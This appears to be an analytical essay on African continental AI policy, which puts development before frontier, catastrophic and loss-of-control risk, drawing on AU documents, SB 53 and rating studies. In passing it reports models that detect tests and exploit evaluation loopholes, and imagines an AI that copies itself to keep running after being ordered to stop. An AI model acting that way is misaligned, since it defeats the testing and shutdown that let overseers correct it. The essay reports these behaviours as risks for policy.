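# Why African continental AI policy puts development before frontier and catastrophic risk

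## What is the disagreement about?

The African Union (AU), an organisation of fifty-five states, and most of its member governments treat artificial intelligence first as a means of development. Their AI strategies deal mainly with farming, health, schooling and jobs, and with the data, skills and electricity that AI needs. They give little space to the possibility that the most advanced systems could kill people in large numbers or escape human control, the danger that worries many AI researchers most. People disagree about whether this order of priorities is sensible for Africa, and much of the disagreement comes from their different starting points.

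One way to rank concerns about AI is to start with what people lack. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) reviews 99 African Union (AU) policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. According to figures in them, about 590 million people in Africa have no electricity, and about 37 per cent use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide. The continent creates roughly 3.1 million jobs a year, while 10 to 12 million young people look for work. The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also identifies a shortage of the data that developers need to build software for African languages. People who rank concerns this way worry most that Africa will miss out on AI, or will get AI built elsewhere for other people's problems.

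The other ranking starts from what AI systems might do. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the new one deliberately leaves to other bodies. The new report and the AU's strategy both cover jobs and disinformation, but the strategy also names bias, privacy and copyright among its first risks.

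### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The newest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT qualifies, but Promagric, a tool the AU has praised for diagnosing crop diseases from photographs, does not. Only a few companies build frontier systems, mostly in the United States and China. Those two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, according to a preliminary report by the UN's forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (as reported by allAfrica, 2026).

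*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the crippling of an economy. The usual example is a person with no laboratory training who makes a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

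*Existential risk* is the extreme case, which threatens humanity's survival or future. An engineered epidemic would be catastrophic if it killed a hundred thousand people, and existential if it left too few survivors to rebuild.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep working after the engineers order it to stop. This might only cost the company money, but it would be catastrophic if the system could do serious damage before anyone regained control. The Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside more ordinary failures such as invented facts and faulty code. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls it "hypothesized" in its account of the report.

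### How capable AI is in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is already out of date. By July, according to allAfrica, the UN panel was reporting that the complexity of the tasks agents can complete doubles every few months, and that agents can use digital tools and finish complex assignments with little or no human oversight. If complexity means the time a person would need, half an hour at the start of the year becomes four hours by the end of it when a doubling takes four months, and a full working day when it takes three. For software, the full working day is the closer estimate. The panel also warned that systems could become harder to monitor and govern as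 they act more on their own.

### What frontier safety policy consists of

Frontier safety policy sounds abstract. In practice it is some testing and a fair amount of paperwork.

Before release, a company's staff or outside evaluators test a new model by trying to get it to do dangerous things, such as planning a cyberattack, and recording how far it gets. This has become harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

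A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing risk as its models grow more capable. Many of its commitments take an if-then form. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will hold it back until a certain safeguard is in place. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and most such risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026.

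Incident reporting works as it does in aviation. A developer that discovers a serious failure must tell a public authority within a fixed time, so that the authority can respond and others can learn from the failure.

Lawmakers have to specify which developers must do all this. It is hard to write a law about "dangerous models" that everyone will interpret the same way, so they set a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model. Training takes *compute*, the specialised chips and electricity that do the calculating, and the number of operations gives a rough idea of how powerful the model will be. A model above the threshold falls under the rules. This is a crude proxy, but developers can work out in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

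California's SB 53 combines most of these pieces in one law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to perform that many.

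California's law requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model before releasing it. Large developers, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, the law defines this as a real and foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Some authors instead set the damage threshold as a share of national income, which matters for small economies.

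Large developers must also publish a safety framework. According to the National Law Review, it must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, governs its internal use of its models and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, among other things. The company must review the framework every year. Developers must report a serious incident to California's emergency services office within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists loss of control of a model among the reportable incidents.

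California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, and companies don't need the state's approval for their models. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this could require further legislation.

### What the African Union can and cannot do

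The Continental Strategy is the AU's plan for how its member states should use and govern AI between 2025 and 2030. It sets out fifteen areas of action, including AI in public services, datasets, skills, investment and ethical rules. The AU describes the approach as "development-oriented".

It is a very different kind of document from SB 53. The highest body of the African Union (AU) is the Assembly, made up of heads of state and government. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, ranks below it, and a Commission serves as the secretariat. Under the AU's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Assembly's regulations apply in every member state, while its directives set an objective and let each state choose the means. States that ignore either can face sanctions. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions are not binding and are meant to "guide and harmonise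 the viewpoints of Member States".

Ministers in the Executive Council adopted the Continental Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The Assembly's categories do not strictly settle the status of a text that came from the Council, but legal researchers have little doubt that it is non-binding. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa* (2026), from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, places African AI strategies near the softest end of international law. They "impose no binding obligation", and no court or tribunal has authority under them to interpret or enforce them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers that the Continental Strategy gives no one at the AU. It can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, get access to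 the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

So the law has to come from national governments. The African Union gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy. Six member states had a stand-alone AI strategy when the African Union published the continental one. CIPIT now counts at least thirteen, although some are drafts. Even a national strategy is not a statute. Kenya's commits the government to review its laws on labour, intellectual property and computer misuse, but it does not change any of them.

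A non-binding strategy can still matter. CIPIT points to a model law on access to information that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2013, which informed national statutes across the continent even though it was not binding. But governments also find non-binding texts easy to drop once political attention moves on, and CIPIT sees that risk for the AI strategies too. Nigeria does not have to carry out what the Continental Strategy promises, and it can write its own rules for frontier models where the strategy leaves gaps.

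### Development first, with risk still on the list

African continental AI policy puts development first but also addresses risk. Minimising harm is one of the Continental Strategy's main aims, and the strategy briefly mentions existential risk. The AU has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which Turobov contrasts with more hesitant positions elsewhere. At a meeting of African ministers in 2024, shortly before the strategy's adoption, a speaker whom the African Union names as H.E. Moorosi asked that global work on the AI "alignment problem" take account of Africa's needs and circumstances. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is central to frontier safety. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also have nominees on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report.

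None of this amounts to a frontier safety policy. The panel only gives technical feedback, and a sentence at a ministerial meeting doesn't commit governments to act. But it does show that the dispute is about what gets money and officials' time first, and how much is left for the rest.

The disagreement involves several narrower questions, some of which have factual answers. What do the African strategies commit governments to do about severe harm? Are there good reasons for putting development first? Does a country that cannot train a frontier model still need rules about such models? Could a catastrophe that begins in a laboratory or data centre abroad reach Lagos or Nairobi? Would today's safety tests detect a model that behaves worse in Hausa than in English? Could advanced AI undermine the development plan itself by taking over the outsourced office work that some countries hope will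 help them grow? The political questions are what African governments have said and how they have voted at summits and the UN, who on the continent works on these dangers, and whether African states have any bargaining power when others write the rules.

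## What do African AI strategies say about risk?

The African Union's Continental Strategy covers many risks, but almost none of them are catastrophic. Its main list, in section 1.4.2, has ten entries under four headings. The only environmental entry covers carbon emissions from AI's electricity use, the fresh water used to cool data centres, and electronic waste. The "system-level" risks are bias and loss of privacy. The "structural" risks are wider gender gaps, lost jobs, unequal access to AI, and threats to intellectual property. The risks to African values are disinformation and hate speech, damage to democracy and human rights (including through technology built outside Africa), and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

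None of the ten entries concerns a weapon, or a system that its operators cannot stop. The list also doesn't rank the risks or estimate their likelihood, so a ministry with money to tackle only two of them gets no help in choosing.

### The section on safety

In section 2.4.4.2 of the strategy, "Addressing AI Safety and Security", the AU defines safe and secure systems as ones that unauthorised or malicious people cannot access, that do not leak data, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach. This definition could apply equally to other computer systems, such as a bank's servers. It leaves out a case that worries frontier researchers a great deal, in which a system does something its makers did not intend even though nobody has broken in.

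The threats that follow are broader than the definition. The drafters sort them into digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud, risks to political systems from fake media, and physical risks as AI becomes part of infrastructure and military systems. A footnote credits *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, an annex to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. So the AU's safety section takes its structure, and in places almost its exact wording, from the frontier safety debate.

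The drafters added illegal surveillance and technology-facilitated gender-based violence to the digital risks, and military systems to the physical ones. The British authors had expressly excluded military uses. The AU also describes how a system that wrongly predicts a conflict could lead each side to raise its guard in response to the other until the prediction comes true. This is probably the closest the strategy gets to describing a catastrophe.

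The omissions matter more here. The AU's text does not cover "weapon instruction", which the UK government listed among the most significant risks that could appear by 2025. The term refers to generative AI pulling together the knowledge needed for physical attacks, including with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The UK government noted that attackers would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, but added that these barriers had been falling.

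The AU also left out the British paper's warning that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which on the paper's own scale means a probability of at least 95 per cent. It left out a warning about over-reliance on fragile supply chains controlled by a few firms too, although this would have fit the AU's concern about foreign technology.

It's unclear whether the AU's drafters left out the weapons entry deliberately. Their wording follows the summary at the top of the British paper, and the weapons entry comes much further down, so they may have worked only from the summary. But they also left out the summary's warning about surprise.

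A more basic problem with the borrowing is that the AU's list of threats runs only to 2025, the year its five-year plan began. The British paper it came from stopped there on the grounds that the technology was moving too fast for a longer forecast. The AU does call for continuous assessment of safety risks and for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, which would fix this if carried out.

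### One line on existential risk

The word "existential" appears once in the strategy's 63 pages, in section 2.4.6.3 on global AI governance. There the African Union recommends that its Commission lead African participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". "Catastrophic" and "loss of control" never appear. "Frontier" appears only in two footnotes, in a citation of a McKinsey report on productivity and in the web address of the British paper.

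Word counts can miss ideas that a text discusses under another name, as the strategy occasionally does. It summarises a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which calls on states to maintain human control over AI and to treat such control as a human rights principle. The AU also asks member states to regulate the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems", without explaining which systems it means.

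The line on existential risk is in a chapter about diplomacy. Eight actions follow it, including training for diplomats, workshops to agree common positions and a web portal listing AI events, but none of them is about existential risk. Diplomacy is a sensible place for the subject, because a state that builds no frontier models can probably do more about existential risk by negotiating than by regulating its own laboratories. However, the strategy doesn't give negotiators a position to argue for.

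In the governance chapter, the AU proposes an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. It also proposes public registers of AI systems, which would record incidents, and incentives for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The registers and red-teaming resemble the incident reporting and testing in frontier safety policy. But a company in California has no reason to apply to the board, and the AU can't require it to.

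### What became of the promised safety work

The AU promised a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference on the same subject, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. It plans to have the centres of excellence in place by the end of 2026, hold a review in 2027, and start the main projects in 2028.

The AU set up the expert group in March 2025, and the group met in Nairobi that December to discuss its plans, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* puts its membership at nine. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, had already requested an advisory group on AI in June 2024, a month before ministers adopted the strategy. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* treats that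 advisory group and the expert group as the same body.

Progress has been slow. In June 2024 the African Union Peace and Security Council wanted a comprehensive study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development "as soon as possible". Nearly two years later, in the Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers were still telling the Commission to speed up work on the study and a common African position.

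The AU's safety centre does not seem to exist. In the same communiqué, issued in April 2026 with about eight months left on the timetable, ministers directed the Commission to "explore the establishment" of a different centre, an African centre of excellence on AI. This would be a general centre for research, policy and training, and would also help bring AI into the AU's own peace and security work.

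Eswatini has moved faster than the AU. In October 2026 its standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane, according to allAfrica. Its name is close to what the AU promised, but the centre is a national project with continental ambitions, and its testing laboratory is still only a proposal.

The promised safety conference seems to have become the AI for Africa Conference, which the AU's Assembly decided in February 2026 to hold annually, following a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. Amani Africa gives no indication that safety is its theme. AI4D's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, written after the strategy came out, calls for an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that the promised one was not already running.

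The African Union Peace and Security Council has become warier of AI. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, read the Council's April meeting as the start of a move away from techno-optimism. In November, AI governance was one of four priorities at security talks between the AU and the European Union, according to allAfrica. But the Council's stated concerns are mostly familiar: cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the weaponisation of AI. The remedy given in the paragraph that lists them is for Africa to get more electricity, computing power, data and expertise.

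Critics of the AU's work on AI and security often want it to cover the same dangers in more depth. Dersso and Habu want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, the environmental costs of data centres, automation and biometric surveillance. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, faults the Continental Strategy for lacking detailed counterterrorism measures and for endorsing transparency without explaining how to achieve it, but neither article raises loss of control.

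### Thirteen countries, rated by hand

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to find out whether the AU is typical of its members. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, all with AI as a central subject. They also gathered AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU.

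They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because the collection was too small and too mixed for statistical text analysis. They rated each strategy's tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how specific its implementation plans were. They sorted the speeches into three postures. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" do a fair amount of both.

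Iluobe and Selvan also divide safety into proximate and structural. *Proximate* safety covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and bias. *Structural* safety covers longer-term dangers, such as AI-enabled power concentrated in a few hands, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. The AU's "structural risks" are a different set and include lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan would count as proximate.

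Development gets a high rating in 24 of their 25 assessments. The exception is Morocco's speeches, at medium. The ratings for safety vary much more:

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
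| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin | Low | Not covered |
| Egypt | Low | Not covered |
| Mauritania | Low | Not covered |
| Senegal | Low | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low |

Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia all score lower for their speeches than for their strategies, and Ethiopia has the widest gap. The essay's epigraph, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI," is a quote from Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, whom the AU named its champion for AI in February 2026.

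The AU's text mentions existential risk only once, but it gets a medium-high safety rating because the safety column measures the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management together. A government can therefore score well by writing at length about privacy and bias. Iluobe and Selvan found that where strategies do discuss safety, they overwhelmingly address proximate risks and give structural dangers "little attention".

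### How far to trust the ratings

The finding on development is solid. Raters would have to have misread many of the strategies to overturn a result of 24 ratings out of 25, and the AU's own text also supports it.

The safety ratings are less reliable. Some of them conflict with the essay's text. The text groups Ethiopia with the countries that focus much more heavily on adoption, but Ethiopia's strategy gets a medium-high rating. It lists South Africa among the countries that stress governance most, yet South Africa's strategy rates below Ethiopia's. Nigeria's strategy shares the top rating, but the text calls the country's position "intermediate". Blending strategies with speeches might explain part of this. Iluobe and Selvan also refer to twelve national strategies in their introduction but thirteen in their methods and table, an inconsequential error that still weakens confidence in their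 work.

The ratings draw on thirty-five statements from eleven bodies, about three each, so one unusual speech could shift a country's rating. The essay doesn't list the statements or report how often the two raters agreed. The raters also left out some statements because of language and translation problems. Five of the six strategies with a low safety rating come from countries whose governments work mainly in French or Arabic. That may be a coincidence (Morocco is a clear counterexample), but it would help to know how the raters handled those texts.

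The biggest problem with Iluobe and Selvan's paper is its main claim about safety, that the strategies barely address structural safety. Neither table separates proximate from structural safety, so the claim rests on their summary of what they read. Their conclusion also changes "little attention" to "seemingly given no attention at all", which is too strong. They count dependence on foreign technology as a structural danger, and African officials often talk about it. The AU includes it in its list of risks, the Peace and Security Council wants Africa to control its own AI technology, and Iluobe and Selvan themselves report that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as governance problems.

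The claim is much better supported for AI systems that pursue their own goals than for biological weapons. The study can't settle much about biological weapons because an AI-assisted attack doesn't fit neatly into either of its categories. The evidence on them comes from the AU's text, which doesn't discuss the subject.

### Nigeria and Morocco against Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire

The national strategies differ in what they would have officials do. Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into explicit categories, according to Iluobe and Selvan. A regulator could start from that framework and add a category for severe harm from frontier models without needing a new strategy. Nigeria still favors AI, which it ties to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy.

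Senegal's strategy, published in 2023, serves the national development plan. According to the African Union's summary, it aims to train people, support solutions to development problems, build partnerships between government and business, and create an "inclusive and trusted" AI ecosystem. The reference to trust is the summary's only hint of risk, whereas the AU's entry for Rwanda mentions mitigating risks in its first sentence. Côte d'Ivoire's ratings resemble Senegal's, with an enthusiastic tone and a low safety score, and its officials' speeches score the same way.

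Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire both get the top rating for how specific their plans are, so vagueness doesn't explain their low safety scores. Their governments worked out how to carry out an AI policy and gave safety a small part in it. But twelve of the thirteen countries get that top rating, so the measure may be too lenient.

Morocco is the hardest case to judge. Iluobe and Selvan write that it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI, but they quote nothing from its documents to show which risks it means. It is also the only country whose speeches they don't rate high on development. Yet its Royal Institute for Strategic Studies titled a report on trusted AI "a lever for change in favour of accelerated development in the Kingdom".

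## Why put development first?

Governments that give safety a small place in their AI policies may have good reasons. Parts of the argument turn up in speeches and strategies. Iluobe and Selvan describe a version in which governments short of money rationally put off risks that look uncertain or distant. At full strength it goes like this:

1. Africa's development needs are urgent and measurable.
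2. Governments have few officials, little money and limited attention, so work on one problem takes effort away from another.
3. African states can do little to control AI systems that companies build elsewhere.
4. Frontier safety is a global public good. It protects people everywhere, whoever pays for it, and richer states have their own reasons to supply it.
5. Governments should put scarce effort where it does the most good.

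If all five hold, African governments should spend on development and leave frontier safety mostly to others. This conclusion doesn't depend on catastrophic risk being low. A minister who believes that advanced AI is extremely dangerous could still want her next ten hires to work on rural internet access.

### Do the premises hold?

Africa has large unmet needs for electricity, internet access, digital skills and jobs. Nigeria generates about 5,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people, according to Heirs Holdings' *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa’s Bright AI Future*. That is at most 25 watts each, enough for two or three LED bulbs. Turobov, citing African Union documents, reports that nearly 300 million Africans live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection and that three quarters of young people lack digital skills. Each year the continent also creates millions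 fewer jobs than its young people need. Climate damage could leave the African economy more than 12 per cent smaller in 2035, according to PwC research reported by HRO Today.

Money is getting scarcer too. The International Monetary Fund estimates that bilateral aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about a quarter in 2025 and expects it to fall a further 12 per cent in 2026, Capital Ethiopia (2026) reports. Together these cuts would reduce aid by about a third in two years. Officials also seem to be short of time, judging by the AU's slow progress on its own study of AI and security.

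But the fair comparison is usually between safety and other AI work, because safety doesn't compete equally with everything on the list. An official who can read a company's safety framework would probably otherwise be drafting a data protection rule or running an AI skills programme, rather than wiring villages.

The claim that African states have little control over frontier systems is mostly right. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The membership figure is weaker evidence, because governments that put safety last would be missing from safety bodies anyway.

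Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. If a Californian company stops its model from helping someone make a pathogen, people in Kampala are safer even though Uganda paid nothing. Laws in California and the European Union already provide some of this protection.

But countries tend to supply too little of a public good, since each can wait for the others. Waiting may make sense for Benin alone, but less so for fifty-five states that could act through the African Union. Some of the work is also local. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and co-authors, who found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. Richer states have much less reason than African states to pay to fix that.

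### What Abiy and Elumelu argue

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, makes a different argument. His line "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI" comes from an Ethiopian Broadcasting Corporation headline, which doesn't show which dangers of AI he had in mind. Opening an AI event in May 2025, he spoke of a choice "not to remain passive consumers of imported innovation", according to an African Union press release. In September 2026 he called on African countries to embrace technological sovereignty (allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026)). His government has run an AI institute since 2020 and is preparing to open an AI university (ENA's *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa*).

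Abiy worries that Africa will move too slowly and end up dependent on others. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, similarly argues that adopting AI becomes "even more urgent" because a few actors control most of the world's data and computing power. Iluobe and Selvan would count that concentration of power as a safety problem.

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian investor who funds young entrepreneurs across the continent, sounds far more sceptical. In London in November 2025, he argued that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks "access to common electricity" (Tony Elumelu Foundation, *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR's Full Remarks*). Taken literally, his argument counts against the Continental Strategy as much as against safety work, since AI for farmers would also have to wait for electricity.

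Elumelu probably didn't mean the remark literally. It was part of a plea for investment in infrastructure and jobs. In Business Today NG's *Tony Elumelu Pushes For Global Investment In AI*, he urges governments, lenders and technology firms to make AI work for everyone and to act now.

### The growth forecasts

The African Union's strategy credits the consulting firm PwC with an estimate that Africa could gain as much as $1.5 trillion from AI, and equates this with 6 per cent of African GDP. These figures are inconsistent, because $1.5 trillion is 6 per cent of $25 trillion, and Africa's GDP is only a little over $3 trillion, judging by eTrade for all's *Africa's AI Revolution*, which equates $1 trillion with nearly a third of current output. Six per cent of African GDP would therefore be less than $200 billion.

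The AU cites PwC's 2017 report *Sizing the prize*, whose regional results give no figure for Africa alone. PwC grouped Africa with Oceania and "other Asian markets" and estimated a gain for the whole group of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6 per cent of GDP, in 2030. The AU's 6 per cent looks like this percentage, rounded.

The $1.5 trillion probably comes from Vera Songwe, a former head of the UN Economic Commission for Africa. TechEconomy reports her argument that Africa could expand its economy by that much if it captured 10 per cent of a global AI market worth $15.7 trillion. But PwC's $15.7 trillion is the addition to world GDP, not the size of a market. The 10 per cent also looks high, because BCG's *Scaling Up Africa’s AI Future* cites a UN Development Programme (UNDP) estimate that the entire Global South will get only 10 per cent of the gain.

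PwC reached the global figure by having its staff rate nearly 300 uses of AI by how much and how soon each would change business. Its economists fed the ratings into a model of the world economy with 57 sectors and 140 countries, and compared the result with steady long-run growth. They described the result as the potential "size of the economic prize" and warned against reading it as a growth forecast. They expected smaller gains in developing countries, where they thought adoption would be much lower.

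The AU bases its other forecast on *The economic potential of generative AI*, a report by McKinsey, another consulting firm. The report estimates that 63 business uses of generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. The AU gives the lower figure as $2.2 trillion, assumes that Africa gets 5 per cent, and arrives at $110 billion to $220 billion a year.

They don't explain the 5 per cent. Africa produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's output, so they are assuming that its share of the gain will be larger than its share of output. That seems unlikely, because about three quarters of the gain comes from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development, and McKinsey expects automation to arrive more slowly where wages are low. McKinsey's later estimate for Africa, in *Leading, not lagging*, is $61 billion to $103 billion if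 companies deploy generative AI at scale, about half the AU's range.

Newer forecasts don't settle the matter. The African Development Bank (2025) expects Africa's GDP to reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 on its current path, or $5.23 trillion with the right conditions for AI. Kate Kallot, whose company Amini builds computing power for African AI, predicted a gain of $2.9 trillion over five years (Fortune, 2025). The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, said another forecast had come to seem credible because it was cited repeatedly, whether or not it was accurate.

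These forecasts are weak evidence. The African Union concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking", but two pages later it concludes from the $1.5 trillion that "the marginal return on investment in AI is high". This doesn't follow even if the number is right. A large total gain is little guide to what one more official or one more million dollars would achieve, which is what a finance minister needs to know. The case for development could still hold without the forecasts, though, because even $60 billion a year would be a lot of money.

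### Mobile money and leapfrogging

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that richer countries went through, and mobile money is the usual example. When Safaricom launched M-Pesa in Kenya in 2007, many Kenyans had access to a phone but no bank account. A customer could give cash to a shopkeeper and send the money by text message to a relative, who collected cash from another shopkeeper, so nobody had to build a bank branch in the village. Elumelu wants Africans to leapfrog in the same way with AI.

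Iluobe and Selvan report some empirical support for leapfrogging with AI in healthcare, farming and finance. AI could plausibly make up for a shortage of crop advisers or doctors, much as M-Pesa made up for a shortage of bank branches.

AI can't make up for a shortage of electricity. M-Pesa ran on cheap phones and an existing mobile network, while AI services need data centres and usually an internet connection. Kenyan officials could also supervise a Kenyan phone company, but they have much less control over a foreign developer that changes its model or raises its prices.

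Armed groups can leapfrog too. Turobov finds that African Union documents from 2024 describe Al-Shabaab using drones to watch AU troops and warring parties using autonomous weapons in Libya. Weak institutions make skipping a stage attractive to governments, but they also make it easier for armed groups to use new weapons.

### Farmers or safety: a rough calculation

Suppose a government has $500,000 a year for a small team. The following figures are invented, but they help show what the disagreement depends on.

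The team could run an AI advice service for farmers. At $10 a farmer, $500,000 would reach 50,000 people. If the advice raised each farmer's income by $20 a year, together they would gain $1 million a year.

The team could instead work on frontier safety by reading companies' safety reports, taking part in international negotiations and planning the country's response to a serious AI incident. Suppose the national economy is worth $100 billion and such an incident would cost 5 per cent of it, or $5 billion. If the chance of an incident in any year is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year. To match the farm service, the team would have to prevent a fifth of that loss, which would be hard for a few people to do.

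The answer changes if the incident is more likely, or if the team's work protects all of Africa, with an economy of about $3 trillion and the same proportional loss:

| Yearly chance of the incident | Share of the loss to prevent, counting one country | Share of the loss to prevent, counting all of Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.07% |

The threshold is 300 times lower in the bottom right corner than in the top left. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and it's even harder to know how much African participation would change. Someone who thinks frontier companies and their home governments will ignore African negotiators should choose the farmers in every case, but someone who thinks a joint African position could shift an international rule even slightly might choose safety.

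The columns differ because of the same public-good problem. A national treasury counts only the benefits at home, so it picks the farm service, while the AU has reason to count all the benefits. This favours doing some of the safety work at continental level, as the AU proposed with its safety centre.

The calculation puts no value on lives lost, and counting them would strengthen the case for safety. It also gives an uncertain benefit the same weight as one that officials can measure after a harvest, and leaves out their option to close a farm service that fails. But the team can be useful without influencing a foreign laboratory. A plan that keeps hospitals or banks running during an AI-assisted cyberattack reduces the damage at home whatever the laboratory does.

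### Is safety a luxury good?

Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the view that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments can take up once they have met basic needs. But they reject it as a full explanation for putting development first, partly because the harms have already started. They report that altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. OpenAI has documented attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. Global Voices' *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions* (2025) describes AI-generated images and videos in Ethiopia that show the country's warships at Assab, an Eritrean port.

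This is a good reply to anyone who wants to postpone all safety work. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants to postpone only frontier safety, because a unit that tracks election fakes won't necessarily know anything about biological weapons or loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan try to connect the two by arguing that disinformation weakens democratic oversight and so makes it easier for a few people to gain power through AI. That is plausible for concentrated power, but much less so for a laboratory accident. (Whether present harms should come first on moral grounds is a separate dispute.)

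A better reply is that some frontier safety work costs very little. Developers covered by California's law must publish their safety frameworks, so officials in Accra can read them for free. A government can name a contact for foreign authorities to call about a serious incident, or require its AI suppliers to report such incidents. The opportunity-cost argument is strong against a new national testing institute, but it gives little reason to avoid work that takes an official a few weeks.

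Safety may also help growth. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) estimates that AI could add up to 15 points by 2035 if companies deploy it responsibly, with clear governance and public trust. The gain falls to 8 per cent with less trust and cooperation, and to 1 per cent in the pessimistic scenario. The African Development Bank also makes trusted systems a condition of the extra trillion dollars it projects. But these are scenarios, and whether people trust a bank's chatbot has little to do with whether a frontier model can help make a weapon.

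### Who shapes the priorities?

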